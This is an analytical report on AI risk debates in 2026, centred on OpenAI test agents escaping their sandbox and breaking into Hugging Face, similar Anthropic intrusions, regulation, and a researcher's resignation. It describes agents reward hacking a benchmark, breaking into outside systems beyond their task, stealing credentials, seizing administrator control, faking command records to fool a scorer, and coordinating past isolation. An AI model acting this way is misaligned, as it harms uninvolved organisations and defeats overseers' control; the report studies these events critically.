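A forecaster can be right about revenue and benchmarks but wrong about whether AI will kill anyone. In the invented table above, the forecasting record is mainly evidence about the first two rows. If the news of 2026 raised them from 50% each to 90% and 70%, the chance of extinction on that path would rise from 4.5% to about 11%, a serious increase. But even if both rows were certain, the chance would be only 18%, because OpenAI's revenue is almost no evidence about what a superintelligence would want.

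The rows are partly connected, because fast progress leaves less time to detect and correct bad goals. Lifland and colleagues make this argument when they say that companies are not on track to make a superhuman researcher safe, and they call for a pause. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that Paul Christiano, who helped write the 2016 paper on the cleaning robot, now thinks AI could take over within six to twelve months. These people's views on speed have earned attention, but their views on what happens afterwards still rest on the same disputed steps.

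Forecasting records may settle little here. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 superforecasters and subject experts to debate threats to humanity. The AI experts' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3%, about eight times the superforecasters' 0.38%. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored 38 shorter-term questions that had resolved by mid-2025 and found that superforecasters and experts had done about equally well. Their records therefore give no reason to prefer one group's extinction estimate to the other's.

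## The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI had built and was testing left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a separate company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. The agents were real, unlike Hamilton's killer drone and Sable, the AI that escapes in Yudkowsky and Soares's book. Both companies and a team of outside investigators have published accounts that agree on the main events, though OpenAI's first statement left out a good deal.

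### What the two companies disclosed

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated 16 July, reported that an intruder had moved through part of the company's internal systems over a weekend. Hugging Face could tell that AI agents had carried out the attack, but not whose they were. It found unauthorised access to "a limited set of internal datasets" and to several credentials, the passwords and keys that its services use. It had no evidence that anyone had tampered with its public models and datasets, and it had informed the police.

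Five days later OpenAI disclosed that the agents were its own. OpenAI (2026) said it had been running ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures whether models can turn known software flaws into working attacks. It had loosened the safeguards that normally make its models refuse such work, to measure the most they could do. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable, unreleased model. According to OpenAI, the agents found a way onto the internet, inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test, and broke in to get them.

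OpenAI also wrote that its security team "discovered this anomalous activity internally". The technical report it published on 26 August gives a less flattering sequence of events than that wording, which would lead a reader to assume that OpenAI had caught its agents attacking Hugging Face.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 8–13 May | Agents in training, stuck on tasks that need files they cannot reach, begin leaving one another notes on a shared internal service |
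| 26 May | Agents use the service to reach the internet, and an internal team notices some unauthorised access around this time |
| 27 June | An alert leads staff to an ExploitGym run, and they decide not to stop it |
| 5 July | After the shared service fails, staff find that agents have taken administrator control of it, and shut it down |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes cybersecurity tests |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again |
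| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 17 July | OpenAI asks Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the attack affected OpenAI's data |
| 19 July | An alert reveals agents attacking OpenAI's own systems |
| 20 July | OpenAI warns Hugging Face about stolen credentials, and the two companies find that they are investigating the same agents |

The attack that OpenAI's team found internally was a later one on OpenAI itself, three days after Hugging Face had gone public. OpenAI took nine days to notice, counted from the first break-in at Hugging Face, twelve from the agents' return to the internet, and 23 from the June alert that staff investigated and set aside. The Decoder reported that it took at least a week. OpenAI conceded that, with hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

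### How the account grew

The damage was also greater than the July statements suggested. According to OpenAI's August report, the agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, downloaded four private code repositories and took credentials for its cloud services and internal messaging. In under 13 hours they went from one foothold to administrator-level control of several groups of machines. They also altered a private repository, but the change never reached a released product. Hugging Face had warned in July that its assessment was incomplete. On 28 July OpenAI added that the agents had used four accounts on four other services.

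METR, working with the research organisation Redwood Research, reported the scale of the attack in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Roughly 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. The unreleased model was responsible for most of the activity. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood, one of the investigators, estimated that GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for about 5% of it (Greenblatt, 2026).

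The investigators behind these figures had only six days at OpenAI's offices, and OpenAI set the scope and could redact non-public information. They had so much material that they had to rely on AI models to read it, and Greenblatt said the models' analysis was often wrong or missed key details. Kahn (2026) adds in *OpenAI’s reports on its AI agents’ attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI had not preserved about 10% of the logs.

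The reports of 26 August also differ about why the agents attacked. OpenAI wrote that they were looking for solutions online. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how an automated scorer worked, so that they could fool it. The agents had read the public paper about the test and expected this scorer to check *how* they had obtained an answer. According to METR, most were not after the answers themselves, because within four hours agents on the message board had worked out how ExploitGym generates them.

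As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never switched on such a check, so the agents could have submitted their answers and passed. Instead, some 700 of them broke into Hugging Face to get around it, which is hard to reconcile with the image of an AI mastermind. METR bases its explanation on what the agents wrote while reasoning. Some did write that they wanted particular solutions, so OpenAI's version is incomplete rather than false.

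In early September, independent researchers who call themselves the Nightingale collective reported finding more agents, apparently OpenAI's, leaving messages on an obscure German wiki. *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* (Nolan, 2026) describes agents editing a chemistry wiki built by a high-school teacher. It also describes agents using other people's access keys to get public data from an FBI crime-statistics site, which bypassed only a restriction on automated use. The researchers think this was a separate group of agents that already had permission to use the web. The activity suggests that OpenAI had other agents misbehaving on outside websites without telling the public, though it does not make the Hugging Face break-in any larger.

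### Tasks that nobody could solve

OpenAI attributes the agents' behavior to reward hacking, the fault that made its boat circle a lagoon in 2016, and its report links to that earlier work. In OpenAI's tests, no model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and some of those are probably impossible. Agents had little need of the message board for tasks they could solve honestly, and 93% of the tasks they discussed there were among the 198, which make up 22% of the benchmark. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up on the board as a solved one.

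Training had made the problem worse. OpenAI had trained the unreleased model to be highly persistent, and later found that the training had sometimes rewarded cheating. One agent, which had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original, found a way to access the original and copied it. The training process gave it a good score, which made similar behaviour more likely. During one of the training runs that produced the model, agents became more likely to probe parts of their environment that they had no legitimate reason to explore.

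OpenAI called the result "misaligned behavior in an outlier scenario". It also reported that models' tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when it gave them the instructions and software that its customers' versions use. The test was preliminary and OpenAI was testing its own product, but the finding is a good reason not to assume that ChatGPT would have done the same. It is less reassuring about research laboratories, where staff run the newest models with fewer safeguards before anyone else has used them.

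### The dispute over "rogue"

Cameron (2026) wrote in Scientific American that the agent "ran amok", under the title *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack*. OpenAI had admitted to the hack, but its statement did not contain the word "rogue". OpenAI described the models as "hyperfocused" on solving the test.

The magazine's second article that day, *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), questioned the word "rogue". It quotes Alan Woodward, a visiting professor of cybersecurity at the University of Surrey, who denied that the agent had run amok: "It was asked to do something, and it did it." He thought it had simply cheated. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, thought "rogue" was fair for behaviour that went well outside OpenAI's intentions, as long as nobody took it to mean that the model had turned malicious. In his view, breaking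 into another company to pass a test was "definitely on the list of not okay" methods.

Neither man thought the agent was malicious. They disagreed about whether it had done what OpenAI asked, and the August reports support Hobbhahn's view that it had not. OpenAI had asked each agent to exploit a particular flaw in a particular program, but the agents at Hugging Face were not doing that. METR found that agents joined the attack even though they recognised in their own reasoning that it was outside their task. Woodward had only the July statements, and his description of the behaviour as cheating still fits the evidence well.

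Stuart Russell of Berkeley offered a looser definition to Tuquero (2026), in *AI agents are hacking systems without any input from humans*, saying that agents may "go rogue" when they take actions their instructions did not explicitly include. This definition covers the Hugging Face break-in, but also an assistant that booked its user into gym classes further ahead than the rules allowed. Read literally, it would cover almost any useful agent, since people delegate tasks to avoid spelling out every step. Maarten Sap of Carnegie Mellon University said an agent could go rogue for various reasons, "but sentience is not one of them".

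The word was no more precise than when Vice applied it to Hamilton's drone in 2023. In Hobbhahn's sense it describes what happened at Hugging Face, but many readers will take it to mean rebellion, for which there is no evidence. "Unauthorised" would have been accurate enough for most headlines. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* suggests distinguishing what the models did from what the surrounding system permitted and what Hugging Face confirmed.

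Stephen Casper, who teaches public policy at Harvard, told Stokel-Walker that the test appeared to be "not particularly well sandboxed and not particularly well monitored". (A sandbox is an isolated environment for running software that might do damage.) OpenAI had just announced that it would monitor an agent's whole sequence of actions instead of judging each step alone, and Casper was surprised that it had not done so before. Joshua Saxe, a security specialist who used to work at Meta, called this kind of testing "totally normal" but thought OpenAI should have physically disconnected the test system from outside networks. Both spoke before anyone outside OpenAI knew about the June alert, which makes their criticism of the monitoring look mild.

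A similar argument followed the August reports, when the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel described the agents on the message board as several "civilizations". Critics replied that the word was needlessly anthropomorphic and drew attention away from OpenAI's responsibility. Kahn accepted their point about responsibility but defended the metaphor because it helped people without technical training understand something they ought to worry about. Some human vocabulary is hard to avoid. The agents did divide up work, and "expecting" a check, the wording used in this account, is shorthand for what they wrote. But "1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated shared out the work of cheating" is easy enough to understand and already alarming, and calling them "civilizations" mostly adds grandeur.

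### "Science fiction that happened"

Willison (2026), the software developer who had repeated the drone story on his blog in 2023, wrote about the attack in *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*. This time he worked from the ExploitGym paper and statements by OpenAI and Hugging Face. Two days later, a TechRadar headline used the phrase "science fiction that happened". Under Hugging Face's own disclosure, one reader called the attack "Literally the plot of terminator 2", and another replied that it was *Terminator 3*.

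The break-in resembles the drone story in that a system pursuing a score attacks a target its designers never meant it to touch. But two companies have logs of the break-in. They did not know they were studying the same agents, and the credentials one had lost matched those the other had found. The break-in therefore counts as an observed event by the standard that Hamilton's story failed. It began inside a test, but it became more than a test result when the agents entered the systems of a company that had not agreed to take part.

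Willison's phrase accurately describes the escape, but it isn't evidence for the other things that happen in science fiction. In *Terminator* the machine wants to wipe out humanity, whereas Greenblatt and his colleagues found that these agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. They mostly tried to deceive an automated scorer. Agents faked the record of a command in more than 7% of the transcripts the investigators studied, but only in small, obvious trials.

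Some agents also ended their own runs on purpose, at the risk of failing, so that others could learn how the scorer reacted. In a film, the machine would more likely fight to survive. Ending their own runs is still consistent with Bostrom's argument, in which survival is only a means to a goal. The agents also collected credentials and administrator rights, which fits his idea of instrumental convergence, though they did so to pass an evaluation. Once OpenAI understood what was happening, it stopped the evaluation and, within three days, shut down nearly everything that used that family of models.

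Nothing in this incident amounts to a path to catastrophe. Booth (2026) rightly notes in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* that similar behaviour inside a hospital or a power grid could have been much worse. This is a small extrapolation, because a hospital's network is made of the same kinds of software as Hugging Face's. Human extinction is a much larger extrapolation, because it would require agents that keep pursuing some goal despite everyone's efforts to stop them.

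Willison stressed a practical, undramatic lesson, which was that a safeguard against misuse had hindered the victim of an attack. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, the models' safety filters blocked the work because they could not distinguish a defender studying an attack from an attacker. Hugging Face had to use GLM-5.2 instead, a model it could run on its own computers.

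### A warning confirmed or a door left open

According to Booth, many people called the incident a "warning shot" and the first real case of the loss of control that researchers had long worried about. The newsletter Techlore (2026) disagreed, arguing that OpenAI had set up a sandbox that was easy to escape and that the first reports had turned this into a legend about a rogue AI. Heidy Khlaaf, who has audited the safety of nuclear plants and is now chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, told Booth that sandboxes are "notoriously insecure" and that this one was never truly sealed, because the agents could use a service for downloading software.

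Techlore's version makes the escape sound too easy. The agents found flaws in that service that its maker did not know about. But staff saw agents misusing the service on 27 June and let the run continue, and explaining that decision does not require an exotic theory of AI.

Explaining the incident requires both security engineering, which shows how the agents got out, and research on misspecified rewards, which shows why they were trying to. If OpenAI had physically disconnected the test, the agents would have tried much the same things but could not have reached Hugging Face. If the agents had reported that their tasks were impossible and stopped, the weak sandbox would have done no harm. The incident therefore quite directly vindicates both the modest warnings about reward hacking in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" and the security engineers who would never have trusted the sandbox. It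 gives much weaker support to predictions that AI will kill everyone.

The break-in also bears on some sceptical claims more than others. It is evidence against the claim that language models could not carry out a long, coordinated operation against real defences. But someone who thinks extinction is a fantasy and wants companies to answer for present harms can accept every fact in the August reports and cite the break-in as a good example, since Hugging Face was harmed and OpenAI was responsible.

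As one remedy, OpenAI plans to have AI models read its agents' written reasoning and flag misbehaviour. Kahn points out that Greenblatt had difficulty getting reliable analysis from such models, which casts doubt on the plan. He prefers the controls that companies already use against dishonest employees, such as limiting what each person can reach and watching the network for unusual activity. These controls do not require an employer to know whether an employee is malicious, and they would work just as well on agents whose motives are disputed.

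### Anthropic's three incidents

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 cybersecurity test runs. On 30 July it announced in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems. That is about one incident in 47,000 runs, so a company that checked only a sample would probably have missed them.

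The Anthropic intrusions are much weaker evidence than the Hugging Face break-in that models can defeat containment. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) explained that a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. Headlines nevertheless treated the intrusions as a second escape, as in Chan's report for Fortune, *Anthropic discloses that Claude broke out of its cage* (2026). The intrusions were real, and the victims had no more agreed to them than Hugging Face had. Chan reported that two of the three victims had not even noticed.

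Only OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, but an AI-generated summary in OECD's *Autonomous AI Models Escape Testing, Attack Hugging Face, Prompting US Investigation* (2026) describes models from OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic all escaping controlled environments and attacking outside platforms, "notably Hugging Face". Any claim about Meta needs a better source than this summary.

OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks, as Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*. Anthropic paused its high-risk evaluations and some reinforcement learning, tightened its requirements for outside testers, and called for a lawful, verifiable way for labs to slow down together.

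### Investigators and regulators

No American law appears to have required OpenAI to disclose the break-in. Booth writes that California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require companies to report an incident only if it risks more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Alex Bores, who sponsored the New York law, said that the version legislators first passed would have covered this incident, and that lobbying by OpenAI and others had weakened it. Laws written for catastrophes therefore missed the kind of smaller failure that might warn of one.

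Kahn argues for a regulator that can compel companies to hand over evidence. He cites Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who said the public would be furious if an aircraft manufacturer limited a crash investigation the way OpenAI had limited the investigation of the break-in. So far, Alabama's attorney general has subpoenaed OpenAI, and he and 14 others have asked it to preserve its records.

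The European Union has gone further. Since August, its AI Office has had the power to enforce the AI Act against companies that build general-purpose models. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported on 14 October that the office was looking into OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), the office had found the documents they volunteered insufficient and sent formal requests for information. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said that AI "must remain under human direction, oversight and control".

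In early December, Bloomberg reported that the European Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could lead to fines of up to 3% of yearly sales. The AI Act's exemption for research complicates the matter, because both companies' agents were taking part in tests when they broke into other people's systems, as Stanciuc (2026) explains in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. People familiar with the Commission's thinking say it could treat the incidents as failures to assess risk during internal research, but some legal experts doubt that the law covers this. The lawyers disagree about whether a test still counts as one after it has damaged an outsider. The Commission says it has only requested information so far and is still assessing the replies. It could open proceedings this month or decide in January.

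## The September 2026 resignation at Anthropic and the charge of marketing

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher at Anthropic, announced his resignation in a thread on X on 8 September 2026, thirteen days after OpenAI and METR published their reports on the Hugging Face attack. He had worked on pretraining for three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives", and that the people building AI believed it could "kill us all by the end of the decade". He added that this was "not a marketing stunt".

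Many people thought the researcher's warning was marketing. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, perhaps as early as mid-October, at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion. If fear of a product makes it seem more impressive, the warning came at a very good time for the company.

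The blogger paddo (2026) reports in *I Agree With Jacob* that the first post in Coxon's thread had 169 million views within five days. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, compares this with Jan Leike's very similar resignation from OpenAI in 2024, which drew 6.1 million views, and Mrinank Sharma's from Anthropic in February 2026, which drew about 1 million. paddo thinks Coxon's thread spread because current staff confirmed it. Lichtenberg suggests that anger about data centres had made the audience receptive. He also describes an "availability cascade", Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's term for a belief that seems more plausible because people keep hearing it. A cascade can spread a true claim as easily as a false one, so the thread's reach is not evidence that its claims are true. Lichtenberg is also wrong to count the views as "over 100 million accounts",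 because one account can view a post many times without agreeing with it.

### What Coxon was in a position to know

Marcus thinks the extinction scenario is absurd, but he was fairer to Coxon than many of Coxon's critics. He rejected attempts to portray Coxon as an entry-level employee or a political operative, and said that someone who had worked at both companies could testify to what people there believed. He saw less reason to trust such people about how the rest of the world works.

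| Coxon's claim | Basis | Support from others |
|---|---|---|
| People building AI believe it could kill everyone | Testimony about colleagues | Two serving Anthropic researchers said much the same |
| Executives sound calmer in the press than in private | Testimony about conversations | Nobody outside can check the conversations |
| Anthropic races because it trusts nobody else to act responsibly | Testimony, with some interpretation | Close to the company's own case for building AI |
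| Neither company is acting responsibly | His judgement | Depends on how dangerous the race is |
| Systems will soon be able to "hack anything" and transform any field overnight | Extrapolation | The Hugging Face attack supports a much weaker claim |

He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but feared that it would have to "cut corners" later, under pressure to race. Several outlets called him a whistleblower, though that word usually implies hidden wrongdoing. He had been at Anthropic for only four months, so the statements of longer-serving colleagues are better evidence than his of what its staff believe.

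Coxon told Axios that models knowing when they are in a test was once science fiction and is now "just a daily fact". Some evidence supports this, although "knowing" may be too strong a word. When Anthropic asked Claude Opus 4 to decide whether the blackmail scenario was a test, the model said in most runs that it was.

### What "more than 10%" rests on

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied to Coxon within hours. "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans", he wrote, and he estimated the chance at more than 10% "within the next decade". He thought Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to have one. Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, wrote in a personal capacity that more senior employees were more concerned.

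Coxon's deadline, the "end of the decade", is about four years away, while Hubinger's "next decade" runs to 2036. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) merged the two deadlines, reporting that three researchers had warned that AI could destroy humans "this decade". If the risk were the same every year, a 10% chance over ten years would mean about 1% a year and a little over 4% by the end of 2030. Someone who expects superintelligence in 2027 might put much more of the risk in the early years, but Hubinger did not say in his post how he would spread it.

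His job makes him a good source on the state of alignment research. To get from "we have no plan" to a probability of extinction, he also has to judge whether anyone will build superintelligence by 2036, whether it will have dangerous goals, whether people could stop it, and whether it would kill everyone rather than do some lesser harm. Alignment research bears on the second question and perhaps the third. The post gave an overall probability without an estimate for each question, so a reader who disagrees with it cannot tell which estimate they dispute.

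Ball's complaint that the number seems "plucked out of thin air, which is not how probabilities work" is too strict, because a probability can express how strongly someone believes something. Forecasters use such numbers for events that will happen at most once. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* more accurately describes the figure as a personal estimate, not a company forecast or a measurement.

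Nobody can check an estimate of the risk of human extinction in the usual way. A forecaster earns trust when about one in ten of the events they call 10% likely happen, and nobody can build up such a record on human extinctions. Even waiting until 2036 would settle little. Suppose one expert says 10% and another says 0.1%, and humanity survives. The first gave survival a 90% chance and the second gave it 99.9%, so the outcome favours the second by a factor of only 1.11. A reader who began undecided between them would now be about 53% confident in the lower estimate. Experts who disagree this much need to find nearer events on which their predictions differ, such as whether new training methods stop agents from cheating.

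Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) explains that inside a laboratory, a 10% chance of extinction can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty, while outsiders hear something like Boeing's head of safety announcing a one-in-ten chance that the next generation of aircraft ends in catastrophe. That second reading is reasonable if Hubinger meant the number literally. If he meant only that he could not rule out extinction, he could have said so without a number.

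The same article sets his figure beside the 25% given by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, but the two figures are for different outcomes. In Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025), Amodei gave a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", which could include disasters that most people survive.

### On television and radio

NPR's *Anthropic researcher resigns amid AI safety concerns* (2026) explained a difficult story fairly well in a few minutes. Its reporter Huo Jingnan described how AI might improve AI faster than safety work could follow, and said "we're not there yet". The programme disclosed that Anthropic gives NPR money. But its only outside voice was Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of *AI 2027*, and listeners heard from nobody who doubts that superintelligence would wipe people out.

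Coxon's complaint is that the industry understands the risks and goes ahead anyway. PBS News Hour's summary of its programme gets this right, but the title, *AI researcher says companies are ignoring catastrophic risks* (2026), misstates it. Megyn Kelly's site promised an explanation of the route to extinction in its headline, *Anthropic Whistleblower Breaks Down the Path* (2026), though Marcus wrote the same day that Coxon had yet to explain one in any detail.

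Ball thought CNN questioned Coxon too gently. Asked how extinction might come about, Coxon pointed to the Hugging Face attack, and Ball wanted the interviewer to answer, "That's all you've got?" It is a good question, because the attack shows agents breaking into a company but doesn't show how that would lead to human extinction. When Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC's *Newsnight* that Hubinger's estimate was "not unreasonable", the presenter Victoria Derbyshire said only "Wow. Oh my god", according to Ball. She could have asked Hinton what evidence would make him lower the estimate.

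Written reports gave more background. In *‘Gambling with our lives’*, Gold, Goillandeau and Goldman wrote for CNN that the revelations were "not new" and that Anthropic itself began when worried employees left OpenAI. The OECD's monitor of AI incidents and hazards, which also lists real intrusions, has an entry for the resignation, *Anthropic Researcher Resigns, Warns of Existential AI Risks* (2026). The resignation was newsworthy, but it was prompted by a forecast and involved no action by an AI system.

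### Amodei asks for a slower pace

On 12 September Amodei published an essay calling on the industry to slow down. The next day, according to paddo, he told CNN that he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him". *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons for his change of mind: AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors, and the Hugging Face attack had shown what a misaligned group of agents might do.

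He proposed three steps. Each leading company would give outside evaluators, such as METR, the kind of access employees have. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from governments where competition law is an obstacle. Democratic governments would then try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step at once, whatever its competitors did.

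Amodei extrapolates from an observed event in the essay, and he distinguishes the two reasonably well. He writes that a more capable but equally misaligned swarm could have done catastrophic damage, and that it is his "worry" that one could take over the internet within 6–12 months. CBS News' *Anthropic CEO calls for slowdown of AI development amid safety concerns* summarised this as a warning that rogue agents could do so "in as little as six months", which gives only the low end of his range and omits the condition that the swarm be more capable. Amodei also adds some drama by calling the agents a "fanatically devoted collective". METR could observe only that they kept attacking, shared what they learned and sometimes ended their own runs to help others.

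Coxon and Amodei agreed more about the danger than about the remedy. Coxon wrote that a solution might require "a temporary ban on improving model capabilities", while Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Forlini (2026) complained that Coxon never said what people should do. Forlini overlooked the ban, though Coxon did little more than mention it.

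Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, believes Amodei is sincere but objects to the plan. He argues that its proposals all benefit Anthropic, which would like governments to make its rivals do the testing it already does. He points out that the law requires banks to admit supervisors, whereas Anthropic would be inviting its own. He also expects that evaluators earning a fraction of what the staff around them earn will eventually apply for jobs there. Amodei does ask governments to make other companies match the first step, so he is not relying entirely on goodwill. But Karpf has identified the plan's weak point, which is who pays the evaluators and who can dismiss them.

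Others in the industry said similar things. In July more than 1,300 employees of leading laboratories had signed a letter asking for ways to slow automated AI research deliberately. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, favoured voluntary slowing and binding rules. Yet according to Nolan, OpenAI told reporters on the day Coxon resigned that it had begun training a model significantly more powerful than its best public one.

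### Criti-hype

The argument that such warnings are a form of promotion predates the resignation. Phillips traces the term "criti-hype" to Lee Vinsel, a scholar of science and technology, who coined it in 2021 for criticism that exaggerates a technology's power and so benefits the companies behind it. Critics can do this in good faith. A professor who believes a company's boasts and denounces the product because of them still helps to advertise it.

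The term means something slightly different when critics apply it to Coxon and Hubinger, because the two were describing technology they had helped to build. These critics usually add a claim about motive or about effect, and each kind of claim needs different evidence.

The British writer Richard Seymour makes the claim about motive. In a post on X that Phillips quotes, he called the risk "100 percent bullshit" and said the industry had been saying such things for more than a decade "as a PR game". That long history counts against his claim, because the people issuing these warnings a decade and a half ago had nothing to sell.

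Serazio grants that the risks may be real, but says the talk of doom is in effect part of the sales pitch, "intentional or not", because investors who have spent hundreds of billions of dollars need to believe that the technology is extraordinarily powerful. "If AI can wipe out civilization", he writes, it can surely deal with a few work emails. His own study of more than seventy AI commercials fits this argument less well, because it found themes such as entrepreneurial empowerment and efficiency. If companies thought talk of extinction sold subscriptions, it is odd that they advertise these themes instead. His argument works better for investors, who may pay for a small chance of owning the most powerful technology in history.

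Marcus also writes about effects, and his charge is the most serious because he wants AI regulated. He believes that a decade of extinction talk has made the leading companies richer and more powerful, and that each new alarm brings in more venture capital. He offers no figures to show that investors were responding to the alarms rather than to the new models they were seeing at the same time. A better argument for his conclusion is that extinction talk may have strengthened the industry by persuading talented people to build AI before somebody worse did, even if it never swayed an investor. Worry about AI led people to found Anthropic, as the CNN report recalls, and Anthropic then joined the race.

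### Whether builders are the right experts

Ball accepts that Coxon and Hubinger were acting in good faith, but he disputes the assumption that people who make a technology know best what it will do to society. He makes the same complaint about optimists such as Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who has forecast that AI could eliminate all disease in about a decade. Drug developers find that forecast hard to take seriously.

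This is a sound objection to part of what the builders say. An engineer who trains models can judge whether anyone knows how to control them. How a pandemic would spread and how armies and governments would respond to a hostile machine are questions for other people, whom television programmes seldom invited. But Ball's rule applies less to Hubinger's admission that Anthropic has no plan. Ball calls the two men "mere foot soldiers", but Hubinger is in charge of the relevant research and is about as well placed as anyone to know whether a plan exists.

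Ball also thinks the vocabulary shifts blame. Readers who are told that agents "go rogue" or resemble a virus may forget the company that switched off the safeguards and left a route to the internet. He would direct attention to fraud, deepfakes and child abuse images. He cites Jack Stilgoe of University College London, who says existential claims may serve as a smokescreen for such dangers, whether or not anyone intends it.

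### Replies to the charge

*AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) answers the cynics most directly. Scott Alexander, the blogger who gave *AI 2027* its livelier style, lists three motives that people attribute to the companies: hyping the product, distracting from present harms, and persuading governments to ban smaller competitors. He calls all three stories "clearly false" and gives three arguments against them.

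He argues first that experts outside the companies are just as worried. He cites a 2024 survey of AI researchers, along with Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and people who gave up money to speak. Kokotajlo, for instance, risked $2 million in OpenAI equity by refusing to sign an agreement not to criticise the company. By contrast, Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, runs a $3 billion AI company and says he isn't worried.

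His second argument is that the leaders held these views before they had companies. Amodei debated the danger with Eliezer Yudkowsky and others in October 2013, when he did not work in technology. In 2017 an adviser Amodei hired at OpenAI proposed a coalition of laboratories to avert an arms race, an idea similar to the second step of Amodei's 2026 plan.

The third is that such plots would be "incredibly dumb". The proposed ban on superintelligence shows how one could backfire, since a company that tells legislators its product may kill everyone should expect some of them to try to outlaw it.

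These arguments make a long-running conspiracy very unlikely, but they don't answer all of the critics' points. Amodei may sincerely hold a belief he has had since 2013 and still choose to express it in the week and wording that suit his company. The arguments also don't address Serazio's objection that the intention doesn't matter. Karpf believes Amodei means every word but still distrusts the plan.

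Phillips, writing in Jacobin for a left-wing audience, accepts that there is hype and that earlier predictions of doom did not come true. But he says the moral of the boy who cried wolf is that "wolves are real", and that false alarms make people slow to respond when a real danger arrives. He wants readers to examine the evidence for each danger instead of asking who gains from warning about it. He points to people with no AI product to sell, including the Bank of England's governor, Andrew Bailey, who is worried about banks' systems. Bailey's warning supports the claim that AI is dangerous, but hardly the claim that it will cause extinction. Phillips says people can take the danger seriously without accepting the claim about extinction.

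Futrelle (2026), in *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, published in The Nation, relies on the summer's break-ins. He compares them to cockroaches, since anyone who sees one can assume there are others. More incidents did keep coming to light, but a larger number of them is no reason to expect a more serious one. Futrelle also quotes Ajeya Cotra, one of the outside investigators, who said that the Hugging Face attack feels "more than 50% of the way" to an AI takeover. Cotra knows the evidence, but her remark is an impression, since nobody has a scale for measuring that distance, and it does not mean that a takeover is 50% likely.

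### Evidence about motives and effects

A warning can help or hurt sales whether or not the speaker believes it. Evidence that a speaker is sincere therefore doesn't rebut Serazio or Marcus, and a rise in investment wouldn't prove that anyone lied.

The best evidence of Coxon's motive is that he left two months before his first Anthropic shares would have vested. He was therefore right to say that he had nothing to gain by "juicing up" the company's valuation. He still owns equity in OpenAI, which would benefit if fear made all AI companies look more valuable, but someone motivated by money would more plausibly have stayed at Anthropic until November.

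A company's sincerity is harder to judge. Outside evaluators cost Anthropic little compared with delaying a large training run while competitors continued, or delaying the sale of shares. Karpf says that Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public". That is only limited evidence against him, because if he believes that less careful companies would take Anthropic's place, he has a sincere reason to keep racing, even though racing also makes him rich. Restraint that cost a company a great deal would be strong evidence of sincerity, but its absence doesn't show whether the company's leaders are cynical or sincerely believe they should keep racing.

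The companies' share prospectuses may be more revealing. Nolan notes that both firms must disclose their risks, perhaps including existential ones, to investors before they list. A company that talks about extinction on television but leaves it out of a document with legal consequences would need to explain the omission.

To measure the effects of such warnings, a researcher would need to compare companies. Suppose that a firm's valuation rises 30% in the months after its chief executive warns of catastrophe, while rivals whose leaders stay quiet rise 27%. The warning might account for the difference of three percentage points, unless the firm had also released a better model. This method would miss any effect that raised valuations across the whole industry. An experiment could avoid that problem by giving investors or corporate buyers identical product information, adding a warning of extinction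 for half of them, and asking how much they would pay.

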